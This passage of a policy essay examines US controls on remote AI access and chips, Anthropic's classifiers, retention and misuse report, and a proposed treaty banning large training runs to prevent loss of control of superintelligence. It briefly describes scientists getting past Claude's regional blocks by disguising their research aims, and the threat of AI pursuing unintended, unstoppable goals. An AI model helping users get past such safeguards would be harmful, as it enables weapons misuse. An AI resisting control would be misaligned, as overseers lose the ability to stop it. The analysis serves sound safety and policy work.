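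No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, then dropped the case once access returned. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the government would have lost, since courts give it considerable leeway on national security. On the text alone, the arguments against the order seem stronger. If BIS kept using the theory, it could apply it to almost any American cloud company, because almost all of them have foreign customers. China's draft rules of October took the opposite position and did not require export licensing for API access.

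For safety, what the user can do matters more than the legal category. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays at home. A novice who gets a working protocol from a hosted model gains as much as one who gets it from a stolen copy. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate on access, with protections like those Vagle proposed for licensing weights. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

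### What a host can check, block and take back

The June order failed as a control on foreigners because Anthropic had not built a way to check users' nationality. User verification is still one of the main advantages of hosting, since a provider can ask who customers are, where they work and why they want a sensitive ability. Nationality is a poor test of risk because most foreigners are harmless and some Americans are dangerous. Anthropic has planned a trusted access programme that would give verified researchers access to Mythos's abilities in biology and cyber defence, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

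A provider can also examine each request. Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly more past them than intended still gets nothing dangerous. This safety margin is wider for Fable than for any earlier Claude model. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Filters mainly check the current conversation, so they may miss a dangerous project that someone spreads over many innocent-looking questions. The provider needs records to catch this. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks, though it admits that the policy causes real problems with customers. Hospitals and law firms, for example, may not want their questions stored at all.

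Finally, the provider can withdraw access from one account or every user worldwide. Anthropic trained the new classifier and restored access to both models within three weeks, and no one else still had an old version of Fable.

### The biological cases in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic described several of these controls in use in its September 2026 report on misuse, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five case studies concern researchers whose work could have supported biological weapons. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the researchers had bypassed Claude's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research.

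In May, for example, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application to fund experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. A filter that looks for laboratory instructions might well pass an ordinary document like a grant application. An investigator with account records can connect the proposed experiment, the hidden location and the disguised purpose, which together make the application suspicious.

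Anthropic banned the accounts, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended. Some of the banned scientists may have been doing legitimate work in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude.

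None of the biological cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. In passages of the report quoted by WDBO, Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it had aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic is no longer certain that its current models are below that level, which matters because the people in these cases were trained scientists.

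Five cases in about nine months are weak evidence of how common such misuse is, because Anthropic can count only what it finds. The regional blocks failed in all five. Later checks did catch these users, which is some evidence for having several layers of controls, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much Claude had already helped them.

The banned scientists could also download an open-weight model. The identity checks, filters and records are all on the provider's side, so even a perfect order against Anthropic would not have affected someone using a downloaded model, and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. A downloaded model may also have been able to do the tasks in Amazon's finding, since Kimi K2.7 could do them and Moonshot had published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

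### The November rule on remote access to chips

A downloaded model still needs hardware to run, and people without enough hardware can rent it over the internet. BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 extends the controls to foreign data centres that let Chinese companies use their chips remotely.

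According to the National Law Review (2026), whoever exports or transfers the advanced chips must apply for the licence, not the Chinese customer. They need one if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts providing that much access later, its owner or operator needs authorisation, even for chips it installed earlier. Those already providing that much access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

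This avoids the legal weakness of the June order. BIS has long controlled chips, and it is licensing them based on what their owner does with them, so it does not need to claim that renting a processor is itself an export.

TPP combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore

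12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

or roughly 750 H100s. With faster chips, a customer reaches the limit sooner. In a rule from January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) used 21,000 TPP as an upper bound for a class of chips that includes the H200, and about 570 chips at that bound would be enough.

The rule is based on capacity, so it covers both training and inference once a customer has access to more than 12 million units. The only use it excludes is commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video, and a company that relies on this exclusion has to file with BIS.

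The limit seems to have been set with large training runs in mind, judging by how much a customer can do just under it. The next table shows how much, assuming 758 H100s run continuously at half their peak speed.

| Training run | Computation (FLOP) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A *Deep Ignorance* model | 2.3 × 10²² | 17 hours |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 53 days |
| Evo 2, full version | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 69 days |
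| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 115 days |
| Largest Chinese runs by October 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 months |
| A run at the 10²⁶ threshold | 10²⁶ | 8.5 years |

The rule could therefore seriously slow a Chinese developer that depends on rented chips for its next flagship model. But a developer could still train the largest of the biological models discussed earlier in a little over two months without exceeding the limit. Fine-tuning falls far below the limit, since O'Brien and colleagues used only two processors when they tried to restore a model's missing knowledge of biology.

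Most inference is too. At a tenth of their peak speed, the same 758 chips could run a model the size of Qwen3-8B and produce over 4,000 answers a second, each a thousand tokens long. A small group that wanted help with a weapon would need a tiny fraction of that. The rule also wouldn't apply to the group unless it was a company from one of the listed countries or was renting on behalf of one.

A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so the limit should apply to a training run spread across all ten. Inference is easier to divide, because each site can answer different users without exchanging data with the others. The rule may therefore constrain training more than inference, depending on how BIS interprets a shared workload.

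Resellers are another weak point. The rule covers access through intermediaries, and exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. But the resellers in the distillation campaigns hid their customers from Anthropic for some time, and a chip exporter is further from the final user than Anthropic was.

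### Costs to foreign users and allies

The June shutdown hurt people who were using the models for defence. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had harmed cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of America's allies. Project Glasswing had about 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, but the list of 26 June favoured American ones. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington on when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

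Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 as a warning about relying on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. If fear of another shutdown leads hospitals and ministries to adopt open-weight models instead, hosted controls could become less useful.

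The November rule gave more notice, since data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. But exporters now need a licence to send certain advanced chips, whatever the quantity, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will end up with someone else. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. A Brazilian university could therefore wait for a case-by-case decision while an American cloud company equips a data centre nearby. The university could rent from that company instead, but a future American order could then restrict its access.

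## Banning large training runs: a proposed international agreement

The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips for a large training run, but it doesn't forbid the run itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter measure, a draft treaty under which the United States, China and as many other countries as possible would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. All four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

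Artificial superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The proposed agreement is mainly meant to prevent loss of control, in which such a system pursues goals nobody intended and nobody can stop it. Its proponents think this could lead to human extinction. Halting large training runs would also limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, since nobody can steal, publish or distil a model that was never trained. The proponents therefore expect a halt to reduce deliberate misuse too.

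### The limits on training

The draft has separate limits for training a new model and for further training of an existing one.

| Computation for the run (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
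| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

A run that needs approval could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had agreed in writing. The developer would have to show its code and data to a technical body set up under the agreement, and use only training methods on that body's approved list. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during the run, which would create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

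The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have prevented Alibaba from training even the small Qwen3-8B, and O'Brien and colleagues would have needed approval from both governments for each of their *Deep Ignorance* models. The technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2 might qualify for an exemption. Much smaller biological models would not need approval.

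Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they propose limiting training computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit slightly below the computation used for models near the frontier in August 2025 because they expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect.

The lower limit for further training is meant mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The proposal assumes that governments can't stop people from running these models but can stop large modifications. Small modifications would not need approval, though they can matter a great deal for weapons. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a model the biology that had been filtered out of its training data,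 they used about 1/800 of the computation that would require approval.

### Counting chips and enforcing the ban

To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would find these clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is easier because few companies can make them.

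Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. At half their peak speed in a low-precision format, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of this size could do a run that legally needed approval, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

Finding every such cluster would be hard. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The legal limit is well below the size they are confident anyone could detect.

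At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

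Member countries could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This veto is a serious weakness in an agreement meant for two countries that don't trust each other, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

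Members would normally respond to violators first with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never signed the agreement. Other members would agree not to treat such actions as aggression. The proposed legal basis is the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though lawyers dispute how far that right permits pre-emptive attacks. These threats would be much less believable against a nuclear power than against a small country.

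A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its registered clusters. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the proposal acknowledges that this precedent is discouraging.

### Why stop training instead of use

Barnett and colleagues distinguish between training, further training and inference, each of which a government might need to restrict. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training new models do much less good, and the government has to control how people run the model.

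Controlling a model is harder once it has been trained, mainly because it then runs on so few chips that authorities would have to watch even small clusters. Barnett describes two options. Authorities could inspect what each chip is computing and look for prohibited work, such as designing a biological weapon, or they could let chips run only approved models. Both are intrusive, and ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem because nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone.

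The tools for controlling training are also closer to ready. Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to setting compute thresholds, tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They judged that no working prototypes exist for monitoring consumer computers or for making models that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous abilities.

This is a good argument for acting early, but it assumes that no existing model is dangerous enough to need such controls. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously help much in developing superintelligence. But the assumption is already doubtful for biological weapons, because Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. The agreement would let Anthropic keep running that model and let everyone else keep running the open-weight models they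 had downloaded. It would mostly prevent the creation of more dangerous models, leaving the danger from existing ones to other controls.

The distinction between training and use may also become less clear. Reasoning models can do more when they run for longer, so a model trained within the limit might reach a dangerous level through heavy inference. Barnett notes that this might require so many chips that only monitored clusters could do it.

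### How long a fixed limit lasts

As training methods improve, the same capability takes less computation. The time until it fits under a fixed limit is

years = log(computation needed now ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

Suppose developing a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit of 10²⁴. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the capability can be developed within the limit after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). Scher and colleagues use this threefold rate, and Kembery cited a similar estimate. Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

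| Yearly improvement | Years until the capability fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Once the time in the last column has passed, anyone could train the model without asking permission, and 16 unregistered chips could do it in about a week.

These rates are averages, and progress can come in jumps, which could arrive with little warning. According to one estimate the paper cites, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

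The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved. Its director could lower them immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. But the largest cluster that could safely remain unregistered would have to shrink as fast as methods improved. If they improved threefold each year, that size would fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues say may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

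Better methods for distributed training would weaken the limits further, because a developer could split a large run among many small sites that each stayed below the registration limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a limit on training effective for decades. The agreement would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on distributed training that could evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned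 research.

The agreement would not restrict research on specific applications, including drug discovery. This exemption makes sense if the concern is superintelligence, but it makes the agreement poorly suited to preventing biological weapons, because a specialised biological model can be dangerous without general intelligence.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check that others were obeying such rules. Some are easy to start, such as interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other mechanisms need years of development, especially those that check what chips are doing.

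Known AI companies are easier to monitor than unknown ones. An automated reviewer could examine their code and report only signs of banned research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the reviewer was given all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Full-time auditors could also work inside the companies, as government inspectors already do at every American nuclear power plant. The number of researchers to watch is manageable too. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of those relevant to frontier development.

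Secret projects are much harder to find because testing an idea can take so few chips. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and the agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 unregistered.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more computing power. If it tried to use a registered data centre, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method in its training code. Scher considers this code review especially valuable, though it could not stop a group with a large secret data centre of its own.

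A ban would also discourage most people from pursuing frontier research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would extend the 4.2 years to 42. The actual time would probably be shorter, since the remaining researchers might be unusually determined and would presumably pursue the most promising ideas first.

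The estimate also assumes that people still do the research. If AI systems could do most of it, a secret project would need chips and a copy of a capable model but very few people, so investigators would have few people to interview and few who might inform on the project. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure whether countries could verify a research ban at all.

### Uranium and encryption

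Supporters of the agreement often compare it with nuclear arms control, which works partly because inspectors can count nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, specialised facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 sites with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, because the chips are physical, expensive and made by very few companies.

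Training methods are more like encryption, which American export controls failed to contain. Researchers published the basic ideas of public-key encryption in the 1970s despite the controls. In the 1990s, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, on the internet, and activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. The government removed most of its restrictions in 2000. The controls may have slowed the use of encryption, and they made American companies sell weaker products abroad.

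Governments have had more success in keeping nuclear designs secret. Under a 1946 American law, information about making nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. But secrecy mattered less for bombs than it would for AI, because someone who learned the design still needed uranium to build one.

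People can copy a new training method for free, but it is useful only to those with enough chips. While dangerous models need thousands of chips, a government can control the chips and tolerate some leaks of methods. As the number of chips needed falls, AI becomes more like encryption, and the comparison with nuclear weapons becomes less reassuring. Toner used a similar comparison to argue against relying on nonproliferation, while Scher and colleagues use the same trend to argue for stopping research into training methods. Toner's conclusion seems stronger for capabilities that will soon need only a few chips. For capabilities still far from that point, slowing the research could delay reaching it by many years.

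### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback is losing whatever benefits better general models would have brought, for instance in medicine, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede this, along with losses to industry and investors. They reply that people could keep using existing models, that specialised research would continue, and that no other field would accept even a 10% risk of extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

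Much of the disagreement is about the probability of losing control of AI. If it is 10%, the agreement could be justified even if it required enormous sacrifices. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny, and worries mainly about biological weapons, has much less reason to accept the agreement, since it would block many harmless models while leaving existing models in use.

The second objection is about state power. Governments would track researchers, read training code and inspect private data centres, and a repressive government could use the same powers against its critics. The paper answers that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. It suggests narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. This answer is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly near. If it is a century away, people would live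 with the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

A country could also sign the agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly kept a weapons programme for about two decades, with tens of thousands of staff. That convention has no inspections, so the case is stronger evidence against unverified bans than against this one. But it weakens the hope that employees would quickly expose a large secret project.

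A country could also cheat openly by seizing the chips on its territory and starting a banned run. The authors considered destroying all AI chips, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the chips were too useful. Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify a halt because chip factories are large and few. The halt would not affect chips already in use, so it becomes less effective with every year of delay.

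Others would rather prepare society for dangerous capabilities than prevent them. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any defence. This is plausible for a new pandemic virus, but it does not show that their ban would cover the models most likely to help create one.

The last objection is that no government would sign. The authors agree that the political will does not exist today, but expect leaders to change their minds if they come to understand the danger. They estimate that if the United States halted without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so the two governments would have to act together. They also outline a gradual path that begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Later, the two countries would warn each other of large training runs, then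 try out inspections, and only then agree to a ban.

Waiting also carries risks. Barnett argues that chips will spread to more places, economies will come to depend on AI, and companies with an interest in further progress will gain influence. He also thinks nobody will be able to tell when it has become too late to act, so he recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. These would also be useful for milder policies. However, politicians would find it difficult to persuade people to act without knowing how much time is left, since the same argument could be made even if the danger never came.

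### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China have taken some early steps in this direction. In 2024, they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. After a summit in Beijing in 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi signalled interest in "guardrails" for AI and agreed that their governments would hold further talks. In an essay for The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote that American media had reported three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government had officially confirmed the list.

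The third topic, open-weight models, is the closest to the spread of weapons capabilities. Loke and Casper think these models are unusually promising for cooperation because researchers in either country can download and test the other's models without trusting anyone. They propose a joint working group of technical experts, which might later agree on standards for high-risk models. The group could compare what models do after hostile fine-tuning, but only once the weights were public.

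After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The July talks on distillation had produced no concrete commitment.

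An incident channel resembles the secure communications in the early stages of the plan by Scher and colleagues. Neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges either country to limit a training run, declare its chips or admit inspectors. In November, American officials were still tightening controls on Chinese access to chips, while Chinese developers were learning to train models on Huawei chips. That makes it harder to imagine the two governments supervising each other's data centres soon, though the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear missile sites while still rivals.
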